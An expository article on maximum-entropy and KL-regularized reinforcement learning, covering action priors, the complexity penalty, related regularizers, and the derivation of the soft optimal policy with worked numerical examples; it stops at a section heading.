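# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and the action-complexity penalty: why staying close to a prior over actions affects exploration and robustness

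## Background: policies, rewards and measures of randomness

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn from a numerical reward to act well over many steps. In the standard form of the problem, the agent tries only to collect as much reward as possible. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random. A more general version instead penalizes the agent for departing from a distribution over actions that its designers chose before considering the task's rewards. Researchers commonly credit the change in objective with better exploration and more robust behaviour.

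### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward R(s, a), and dynamics p(s′|s, a) that give the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

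Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these ideas with a column of five cells. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell. In the three cells between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can move up or down, and each move always succeeds. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move.

The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

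G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third move contributes 0.81. We can interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. In this small problem, an agent with γ = 0 ignores everything beyond its next move, so only cell 3 has any value to it. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward, so moving up from cell 2 is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can always turn round later.

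Two functions summarise how good a policy is. The value V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. For the best possible policy these become V\* and Q\*, and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V\*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The equation reduces a problem about whole futures to a problem about one step. Value iteration solves it by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The results for the column of cells with γ = 0.9 are below, alongside the value of an agent that flips a fair coin at every step.

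| Cell | Q\* of moving up | Q\* of moving down | V\* | Value of coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The best policy moves down in every cell, and it is deterministic. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy. A random choice in a state earns the average of the action values there, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. For example, an agent in cell 2 that flips a coin once to choose its action and acts perfectly afterwards expects 0.81 instead of 0.90. Murphy shows that, for any policy π, switching in every state to the action with the highest Q_π never lowers the value of any state. Repeating the switch must end at an optimal policy, since there are only finitely many deterministic policies (eight in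 the column of cells). Randomising between two actions of equal value does not change the expected return.

A preference for random policies therefore needs a reason from outside the problem as stated. One reason is that the agent may not know the rewards or dynamics. An agent that always moves up from cell 1 never finds out that the bottom cell gives a reward, and learning methods that estimate action values from experience need samples of every action in every state. Another reason is that the agent may not see the full state. Suppose a goal lies between two cells that look identical, so the agent must move left from one and right from the other. A fixed rule without memory fails from one of the two cells, while choosing the direction by coin flip eventually succeeds from both.

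Neither reason makes randomness ideal. An agent could keep a probability distribution over what it does not know, update it with each observation, and plan using those beliefs. In principle this solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, but it takes too much computation in most problems. Acting randomly is a substitute that takes little computation, and the last column of the table gives an idea of how much worse the agent does when it did not need the randomness.

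### Entropy and KL divergence

To reward or penalise randomness, one has to measure it. The Shannon entropy of a policy in a state is

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose an agent on a grid moves north, east, south and west with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three moves contribute 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230 nats, and the fourth contributes nothing because 0 log 0 is defined as 0, so the entropy is 0.802 nats. The maximum for four actions is log 4, or 1.386 nats.

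The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a policy with a second distribution π₀, here an action prior:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over actions is the expected log-ratio of the first to the second when actions are drawn from the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Against a uniform prior, which gives each move probability 0.25, the grid agent's divergence is 0.721 − 0.045 − 0.092 = 0.584 nats. When the prior over four actions is uniform, any policy's entropy and divergence add up to log 4.

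| Probabilities of the four moves | Entropy | KL(policy‖uniform) | KL(uniform‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.219 | 2.075 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.802 | 0.584 | infinite |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.386 | infinite |

The last two columns differ because KL divergence is asymmetric. The gap is small for mild policies and grows as some moves become rare. The divergence is infinite when the first distribution uses an action to which the second gives zero probability, because the log-ratio divides by zero. The penalty puts the policy first, so the divergence stays finite when the policy drops actions but not when it adds one that the prior rules out. For example, giving up three of four equally likely moves gives a divergence of 1.386 nats. If the prior is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, any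 use of the fourth move, however rare, makes the divergence infinite.

For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative. For example, a uniform density over an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of about −2.3 nats. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the entropy of the action choice in a state from the entropy of whole behaviour sequences and from that of the states and actions an agent visits. These quantities are related, but a high value of one does not guarantee a high value of another.

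### History of the objective

Some early work in reinforcement learning used entropy to aid optimisation. *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) tested variants of REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters to make well-rewarded choices more probable. The tasks had no sequence of states; the algorithms searched for the optima of several known functions. A variant that included an entropy-maximisation strategy did especially well on the more hierarchically organised functions.

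Control theorists reached a related objective while looking for problems that a computer could solve. In *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Kappen (2005) considered a controller steering a system subject to random noise, with a penalty proportional to the square of the control effort. The equation for the lowest achievable total penalty is normally non-linear and becomes intractable in high dimensions. Kappen showed that a logarithmic transformation makes it linear, provided that control is penalised less in directions where the noise is stronger. One can then estimate the best control by simulating the system without any control and averaging the random pushes, giving more weight to runs that ended well.

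The noise acts as a temperature in this theory and changes which controller is optimal. In one of Kappen's examples, a particle has to pass through one of two slits. If the noise has variance ν per unit of time, the optimal controller steers towards the midpoint between the slits until 1/ν units of time remain, then steers towards one of them. A controller that ignores the noise steers towards one slit from the start.

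In 2006, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* extended the idea to discrete states. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly, and the control cost is the KL divergence between those and the "passive" probabilities that hold when it does nothing. The controller cannot move to a next state that has zero passive probability, so it cannot jump straight to the goal. With this cost, minimising over all possible controls has a closed-form solution, and an exponential transformation makes the Bellman equation linear.

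*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. Heads costs 1, tails costs 0, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time removes that cost but incurs a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27, at a total cost of 0.38. The optimal action is random, even though the problem is fully known, because the controller minimises the sum of the outcome's cost and the divergence.

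Todorov's penalty applies to next states, not actions. It equals a penalty on actions when each action leads with certainty to its own next state, but the two can differ when transitions are random. Kappen's quadratic effort penalty is of the same kind, because the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered systems over a short interval is exactly quadratic in the control.

Todorov mainly claimed that this construction made problems faster and easier to solve. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method found shortest-path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the problem. He also took an ordinary machine-repair problem, which lacks the required structure, and approximated it with one that has it. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the true optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. These results have little bearing on exploration,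 but Todorov also noticed that the method favours states from which several routes lead to the goal, because a controller there can act more randomly. He described this as a preference for error tolerance.

Entropy was also used in the study of imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward that explains someone's observed behaviour, but many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. To resolve this ambiguity, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the observed features on average. Under this distribution, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Their data covered over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They discarded roughly 30% of the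 trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and fitted the model to a fifth of the rest. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4% for a model that simply picked the fastest route. The gains are modest, and predicting what people do is a different task from acting well.

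The 2008 model relied on an approximation when actions had random outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this approximation by measuring the uncertainty of each action given only the states revealed so far, since an agent cannot react to outcomes that have not happened yet. The resulting algorithm is value iteration with the maximum replaced by a smooth "softmax", the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the principle into a general technique for control and game-theoretic settings where information arrives over time.

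Versions with deep neural networks appeared from 2017. The best known, soft Q-learning and soft actor–critic, train networks to estimate values that include the entropy bonus. By then the idea had several names. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, lists Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and stochastic optimal control alongside maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and treats them as one framework in which choosing actions is a form of probabilistic inference.

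### Two claims: exploration and robustness

As the maximum-entropy objective spread through deep reinforcement learning, the arguments for it shifted from tractability and the handling of ambiguity to the behaviour of the trained agent. *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (2024) states the usual view that the formulation is known to improve "the exploration and robustness of policies by promoting stochasticity". Exploration and robustness can each mean several things, and evidence that the objective improves one of them in one sense does not show that it does so in the others.

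Exploration may mean trying many actions in a given state, reaching many different states, or seeking out actions whose consequences are poorly known. It may also refer to randomness during training, which can keep a policy from settling too early on a mediocre solution. An agent can try many actions in every state and still rarely reach some states. In a longer version of Murphy's column, with 99 cells between the two ends, a coin-flipping agent has the highest possible entropy in every cell, but if it starts next to the top it reaches the bottom in only one episode out of a hundred on average.

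Robustness is an equally loose term. It can mean that a policy still earns a good return after the rewards change, after the dynamics change, or when some of its actions go wrong. Todorov's error tolerance is closest to the third meaning. Ziebart and colleagues proved a worst-case guarantee in 2010, but it bounds the error of someone predicting the agent's actions and does not bound the agent's return.

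## The action prior and the complexity penalty

An agent with an action prior π₀ gives up some reward for every departure from it. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t) − α KL(π(·|s_t)‖π₀(·|s_t)) ) ]

where the dots stand for the whole distribution over actions in state s_t. The temperature α is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward.

In Murphy's column of cells, suppose the prior gives each of the two actions probability 1/2. An agent that always moves down from cell 1 collects a discounted reward of 0.81. Each of its three moves diverges from the prior by log 2, or 0.693 nats, for a discounted total of 1.88 nats. An agent that follows the prior incurs no penalty and scores 0.17 at any α. At α = 0.1, always moving down is better, with a score of 0.81 − 0.1 × 1.88 = 0.62. At α = 0.5 its score falls to −0.13, so following the prior is better. The two policies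 tie at α = 0.34. At any positive α, the best policy lies between these two. It reweights the prior towards actions with high value, using a formula derived in the next section.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, define an "information cost" for each single action, log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]. Subtracting α times this cost from each reward gives the same objective, because the average cost under the policy is the KL divergence. The cost of a single action can be negative, although the average cannot. For example, if the grid agent moves north with probability 0.7 and south with probability 0.1, and the prior is uniform, the information cost is 1.03 nats for a move north and −0.92 nats for a move south.

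Designers fix the prior as part of the problem statement, before the agent learns anything about the task. Fox and colleagues recommend a prior that contains everything the designers know and nothing more. If the designers know that walking into a wall is usually a bad idea, they can give that move a low probability. In standard Q-learning, which estimates action values without a penalty, they can only remove the move or keep it. A wrong prior can slow learning. Fox and colleagues used a uniform prior in their own experiments.

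### The penalty as an information cost

The name "complexity" comes from coding theory. Suppose an agent's moves are recorded with an efficient code designed for the prior π₀. More probable moves get shorter messages, with a length of −log π₀(a) for move a. If the agent follows π instead, its messages are longer on average than they would be under a code designed for π. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani describe the KL divergence as this average difference in length. When the prior makes four moves equally likely, each message takes 2 bits, or 1.386 nats. The grid agent would need only 0.802 nats per move with its own code, so its divergence is 0.584 nats. An agent that follows the prior also uses 1.386 nats per move, but its divergence is zero because the code was designed for it.

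Tishby and Polani apply the same idea to whole courses of action. Any choice at a junction can be split into a series of yes-or-no decisions, so a route through a maze becomes a string of bits, and its complexity is the number of bits. For random environments and endless tasks, they replace this count with an expected KL divergence, the "information-to-go", which satisfies a Bellman equation just as the value does. Each step contributes one term for the agent's decision, log [π(a|s)/π̂(a)], and another for how much the next state differs from what a prior over states would predict. The action penalty keeps only the decision term. Their action prior π̂ is the agent's own policy averaged over all states, so it is not fixed in advance.

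Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach the same formula without reference to codes. They begin with a molecule that moves freely in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log p. They then impose three conditions on any cost of narrowing down possibilities. The cost must depend only on the probability of the outcome given the starting point, it must change monotonically with that probability, and the costs of two successive narrowings must add up to the cost of doing both at once. The probabilities of successive narrowings multiply, so the cost function has to turn products into sums, and only a multiple of the logarithm meets all three conditions. For example, picking one of eight equally likely options has a cost of log 8, the same as halving the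 options three times at log 2 each.

A decision in this theory turns an initial distribution over choices, the prior, into a final one. The decision-maker maximises expected utility minus 1/β times the KL divergence of the final distribution from the prior, where 1/β plays the role of α. When β is very large, the decision-maker always finds the best option. When β = 0, it has no resources for deliberation and chooses according to the prior. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope that must choose which way to flee before it can compare every path. The theory is part of the study of bounded rationality, or decision-making under limited resources, which Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe as an open problem in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and economics.

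How well the penalty measures real effort depends on how the agent selects actions. If an agent draws candidate actions from the prior and accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted actions follow π, it needs at least e^KL draws on average. Always choosing the same one of four actions that are equally likely under the prior therefore takes an average of four draws. But a neural network takes the same time to output a deterministic policy as a random one, and the penalty does not count the network's memory or training. Ortega and Braun also allow the work required per bit to vary between devices, since turning a train around takes more work than moving a molecule. The axioms therefore determine the form of the penalty but not the value of α, and they apply to reinforcement learning only if departing from the prior is what uses up the scarce resource.

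### Related penalties

Several other quantities in reinforcement learning look like the complexity penalty, and some use the same KL formula with different distributions. They can have completely different values for the same policy. The table compares them for an agent that always moves north on a grid, where each of the four moves always leads to a different cell.

| Quantity | What it compares the agent's policy with | Nats per step |
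|---|---|---|
| Complexity penalty | A fixed prior, here uniform over the four moves | 1.386 |
| Entropy bonus | Nothing; it rewards randomness directly | 0 earned, of a possible 1.386 |
| KL to the previous policy | The policy before the latest update | 0 once training has settled |
| Mutual information | The agent's own policy averaged over states | 0 |
| Todorov's penalty | Next states under passive dynamics, here a random walk | 1.386 |

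The entropy bonus is the closest relative. With |A| available actions,

α H(π) = α log|A| − α KL(π‖uniform)

so an agent with an entropy bonus receives α log|A| per step and pays the complexity penalty out of it. Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, note that the objective with a prior reduces to the usual entropy objective, up to a constant, when the prior is uniform. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, recover entropy from a generalised KL divergence by giving every action a weight of 1 instead of a probability. Four actions then have a total weight of 4, which is the source of the extra log 4. The constant makes no difference to the best policy if every state has the same number of actions and the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts. When either condition fails, the two objectives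 can favour different policies.

Trust-region methods penalise the KL divergence from the policy before its latest update. This limits how fast the policy changes, but the reference moves with it. Suppose one of two actions is better by α, and both policy and prior start at fifty-fifty. Under a fixed prior, the best policy chooses the better action 73% of the time, however long training lasts. If the penalty is instead for distance from the previous policy, each update multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by e, and its probability reaches 99.995% after ten updates. A trust region can therefore make learning steadier without leaving any randomness in the final policy. Brekelmans and colleagues also distinguish penalties on the policy from penalties on how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, as in relative entropy policy search.

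*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) relates the methods of Todorov and Kappen to preferences about the inputs an agent receives, and the bonus in soft Q-learning and soft actor–critic to the entropy of its actions. Todorov's penalty, which applies to next states, can be much smaller than the action penalty when moves are unreliable. If half of all moves on the grid go in a random direction, the agent that always tries to go north does so 62.5% of the time. Its action penalty is still 1.386 nats per step, but its penalty on next states falls to 0.313 nats. In general, the penalty on next states cannot exceed the penalty on actions when the passive dynamics are those that the action prior would produce, because the environment can reduce the difference between two policies but cannot increase it.

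### Mutual information and learned priors

Reading the penalty as an information cost gives an odd result when the prior is uniform. According to *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, an agent that minimises its need to process information should show structured, repetitive behaviour. Always moving north is completely repetitive and requires no information about the state, which is why its mutual information in the table is zero, yet it incurs the largest possible penalty against a uniform prior.

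One can remove this cost by choosing the prior to suit the policy. Let p(s) be the fraction of time that the agent spends in state s, and let π̄ be its policy averaged over those states. The average penalty splits into two parts:

Σ_s p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀) = I(S; A) + KL(π̄‖π₀)

Here I(S; A) is the mutual information between states and actions, the average number of nats of information that the state provides about the action. The second part depends on the prior and is zero when π₀ = π̄, so the best prior is the average policy. For example, if an agent goes left in half of its states and right in the other half, and never uses its two remaining actions, its penalty against a uniform prior is 1.386 nats per step. Half of that, 0.693 nats, is mutual information. The other half comes from never using two of the actions, and optimising the prior removes it.

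Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, turned this into a learning method called MIRL. They were concerned that an entropy bonus spreads probability over all actions, including ones that are rarely useful. MIRL keeps a running average of the policy in the states it visits and uses that average as the prior when it updates its action values. On the small fraction of steps when a standard Q-learning agent would explore by picking an action uniformly at random, MIRL draws one from the learned prior instead.

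The first tests of MIRL used two grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. In a corridor of 3 by 20 cells with the goal on the right, MIRL learned faster than both ordinary Q-learning and soft Q-learning with a uniform prior. This task should suit MIRL, since the same action is best almost everywhere. In the other task, an 8 by 8 grid, the agent has to move left exactly once. A prior learned from frequent actions could have hurt performance there, but MIRL did about as well as the other methods.

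They then compared MIRL with soft Q-learning and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no penalty, on 19 Atari games, training each agent for 50 million environment steps. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human 100%, MIRL's median score at the end of training was about 30% higher than that of soft Q-learning and 50% higher than that of the DQN. MIRL reached soft Q-learning's final level in about half as many steps. Its advantage is smaller when each method is judged by its best snapshot in each game.

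| Best snapshot, 19 Atari games | DQN | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised score | 356% | 389% | 413% |
| Games in which the method scored highest | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Score in *Up N Down* | 183% | 231% | 394% |
| Score in *Alien* | 102% | 51% | 40% |

Most of MIRL's gain seems to come from using the learned prior to estimate values, rather than from better exploration. When Grau-Moya and colleagues gave soft Q-learning the same exploration rule as MIRL on eight of the games, it improved only slightly. MIRL weakens the penalty as its value estimates improve and approaches ordinary Q-learning towards the end, so the results are more about learning speed than about the best policy under a lasting penalty.

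The mutual-information penalty also lacks the entropy bonus's incentive to keep trying alternatives, which is a reason people use the bonus. A policy that takes the same action in every state incurs no penalty. An action that the agent seldom takes becomes less likely under the prior, and taking it is then penalized more. The MIRL paper acknowledges a problem with actions that are essential once but bring a large negative reward everywhere else. MIRL may assign such an action so little probability that the agent never discovers its use. The paper suggests mixing in some uniform exploration. A prior learned in this way also depends on the task's rewards, unlike the fixed priors in the rest of the subject, including those that designers take from earlier tasks or pretraining.

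### Duplicate actions

An entropy bonus makes an agent's behavior depend on how its designers list the available actions. Suppose a control panel has one button for "left" and three for "right", and both directions earn the same reward. Entropy is highest when the agent presses all four buttons equally often, so it goes right 75% of the time. Without a bonus or penalty, the agent would have no reason to prefer either direction.

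Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for deviating from a uniform prior over buttons does not help, since that prior also puts 75% on going right. The designers have to define the prior over effects. If they give the left button a probability of 1/2 and each of the three right buttons 1/6, the agent follows the prior and goes each way half of the time. Adding a fourth right button does not change this if they divide the same half among all four. This works only when the designers know which buttons do the same thing. If actions are only similar, they have to decide how similar two actions must be to count as the same.

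Duplicate actions can also occur in a later state. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) considers an agent that can either finish at once or move to a second state and choose there among n actions. Every route earns the same reward. With an entropy bonus and no discounting, the choice among n actions adds α log n to the second state's value, so the agent finishes at once with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10% when n is nine. Under a uniform prior in each state, the choice adds no value, and the agent finishes at once half of the time, whatever n is.

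Some dependence on the number of actions remains under a uniform prior. The penalty for choosing one of n actions with certainty is α log n, so it grows with the number of actions. Suppose α = 0.5 and one action is better than each of the others by 1. The agent takes it 71% of the time if there are four actions and 10% of the time if there are 64. The entropy bonus gives the same figures. Mohammadpour and colleagues prove that for a broad class of regularisers, including entropy, the gap between the regulariser's largest and smallest possible values grows with the number of actions. They propose dividing the regulariser by that gap, which for entropy means dividing the temperature in each state by log|A|. In the two-state example, this makes the probability of finishing at once 1/3 for every n above 1, which is still not one half.

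They tested the remedy on a molecule-design task in which the agent adds fragments one at a time and the number of possible additions varies from molecule to molecule. Standard soft Q-learning tended to pass through molecules with many possible additions. The version with the corrected temperature had a higher median reward throughout training than either the standard version or a generative flow network, which learns to produce molecules in proportion to their scores. This is good evidence that the length of the action list distorts the entropy bonus in practice. The experiment did not test a prior over effects.

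### Long episodes

With four actions, an entropy bonus adds as much as 1.386α to the reward at each step. If the agent can influence when an episode ends, this gives it an incentive to prolong the episode. The complexity penalty adds at most zero, so it never rewards the agent for continuing.

Mohammadpour and colleagues analyse a minimal case in which one action ends the episode and n others return the agent to the same state. Suppose n = 3 and every action has a reward of −1. Without discounting, the entropy-regularised agent exits on any given step with probability 1 − 3e^(−1/α). With a uniform prior, this probability is 1 − ¾e^(−1/α).

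| α | Exit probability, entropy bonus | Average steps | Exit probability, KL penalty | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 7.12 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 1.0 | No finite solution | – | 0.72 | 1.38 |

Choosing at random among the three loops has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats. Once α exceeds 0.91, the entropy bonus exceeds the per-step penalty, and the agent does best by never leaving. Discounting keeps the values finite but does not remove this incentive to stay. Under the KL penalty, the exit probability cannot fall below the prior's 25%.

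The same threshold explains one of their experiments. An agent starts in one corner of a grid with n dimensions and receives a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. It has 2n actions, one in each direction along each dimension. With α = 0.4, soft Q-learning took a very long time to reach the goal in grids with more than six dimensions. The maximum bonus per step is 0.4 × log 12 = 0.99 with six dimensions, just under the penalty, but 1.06 with seven. Their corrected version stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

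A complexity penalty can encourage an agent to end the episode when staying in it requires precise behaviour. If a robot earns 1 per step for remaining upright, and only one of four actions equally likely under the prior keeps it upright, each upright step is worth 1 − 1.386α after the penalty. Falling over therefore becomes more attractive as α rises.

### Continuous actions and units

The entropy of a continuous action depends on the action's units. Multiplying an action by c spreads its probability density over an interval c times as wide and adds log c to the entropy. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of an engineer who converts a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared. One metre per second squared is about 11,800 feet per minute squared, so the conversion adds 9.4 nats per step for each dimension of the action, though the robot moves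 as before.

Multiplying the action by a factor c divides the densities of both the policy and the prior by c, so their ratio and the KL divergence stay the same. This requires rescaling the prior along with the action. If an engineer changes the unit but keeps a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, that prior now represents a different distribution over physical actions.

When episodes have a fixed length, the extra log c is a constant, so it doesn't change the best policy at a given temperature. But units do affect algorithms that adjust the temperature to reach a target entropy. Soft actor–critic commonly uses a target of −1 nat per action dimension. If an action ranges only from −0.005 to 0.005, even a uniform policy has an entropy of −4.6 nats, so the agent cannot reach the target and the algorithm keeps raising the temperature. Mohammadpour and colleagues observed this on simulated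 control tasks with narrow action ranges, where temperatures became very high and learning failed.

The cancellation in the KL divergence holds for any reversible change of coordinates, including non-linear ones, but a uniform prior may not stay uniform under a non-linear change. For example, a prior that is uniform over a steering angle is not uniform over the tangent of that angle. Choosing a uniform prior therefore still means choosing which differences between actions count as equal.

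## The soft optimal policy

Under the complexity penalty, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value.

### A single decision

Suppose an agent makes one choice, and action a earns reward r(a). It picks probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − α Σ_a π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

To make the probabilities sum to 1, we subtract λ(Σ_a π(a) − 1) from the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero.

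r(a) − α log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ] − α − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α) times a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities sum to 1 only if that factor is 1/Z, so

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ_a π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α)

Substituting π\* into the objective gives the soft value V = α log Z, which is the maximum because the objective is concave. The agent never drops an action that the prior allows. If such an action had zero probability, the logarithm ensures that moving a small enough amount of probability to it would increase the objective.

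Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, reach the same result without calculus. They rearrange the objective into

score of π = α log Z − α KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so the optimum is unique. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) uses the same argument with integrals, so it covers continuous actions. The identity also gives the exact amount by which any other policy falls short of the optimum.

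For example, take three actions with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Prior | α | Optimal policy | Expected reward | KL from prior | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.554, 0.371, 0.075 | 0.851 | 0.209 | 0.746 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.881, 0.119, 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.733 | 0.903 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.363, 0.243, 0.393 | 0.558 | 0.406 | 0.355 |

With a uniform prior and α = 0.5, an agent that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of 0.591 nats from the optimal policy, so it scores 0.746 − 0.5 × 0.591 = 0.451.

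The odds between two actions are their prior odds multiplied by exp of the reward difference over α. In the last row, the prior makes the third action 8 times as likely as the first. The reward difference of 1 divides those odds by e², or 7.4, so the agent still takes the third action, which is worthless, slightly more often than the first, which is the best. Lowering α to 0.1 with the same prior would reduce the third action's probability to 0.0003.

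Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, but multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. The temperature α therefore means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

With a prior, the soft value always lies between the prior's average reward (0.6 for the uniform prior here) and the best reward. Using an entropy bonus instead adds α log 3 to the uniform prior's soft value. At α = 0.5, the soft value is then 1.295, which is more than any action earns.

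### Many steps

When there are later steps, the agent has to weigh what an action leads to as well as its immediate reward. Let V\*(s) be the best achievable return minus weighted penalty from state s. The soft value of an action is then

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V\*(s′)

Q\* includes all later penalties but leaves out the penalty for the current choice. The choice in state s is therefore a single decision with Q\*(s, a) in place of r(a), and the one-step solution carries over:

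V\*(s) = α log Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(Q\*(s, a)/α)

π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( [Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)] / α )

The first two of these three equations make up the soft Bellman equation. It is the ordinary Bellman optimality equation with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth average that favours high values.

Value iteration solves this equation. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) prove that it converges in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, using an argument they credit to Fox and colleagues. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most ε in any state. After discounting, the action values they imply differ by at most γε. Raising every action value by γε multiplies each exponential by exp(γε/α). This common factor can be taken out of the sum, so the soft value rises by exactly γε. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, whatever the temperature.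 With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error at least tenfold. Without discounting, the argument fails, and a large enough entropy bonus can leave the equation with no finite solution, as in the example with three loops.

In Murphy's column of three cells, with γ = 0.9 and a prior of 1/2 on each move, the solutions are:

| Cell | V\* as α → 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α → ∞ | Probability of moving down, α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
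|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

As α approaches zero, the largest exponential dominates the sum, and V\* approaches the ordinary optimal value among the actions that the prior allows. As α grows, the exponentials become nearly equal, and V\* approaches the value of following the prior, which here means flipping a coin. At α = 0.1, the agent almost never moves up from cell 1, because doing so ends the episode with no reward. It moves up from cell 2 about 6% of the time, because it can usually recover.

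The identity for a single decision extends to many steps. A policy's value falls short of V\* by α times its KL divergence from π\*, discounted and summed over the states it visits. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves this for a class of control problems. In the column, always moving down from cell 1 at α = 0.1 diverges from π\* by a discounted total of 0.097 nats, so it should score about 0.010 less than the optimum of 0.632, which matches the 0.62 calculated earlier.

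### States with many good continuations

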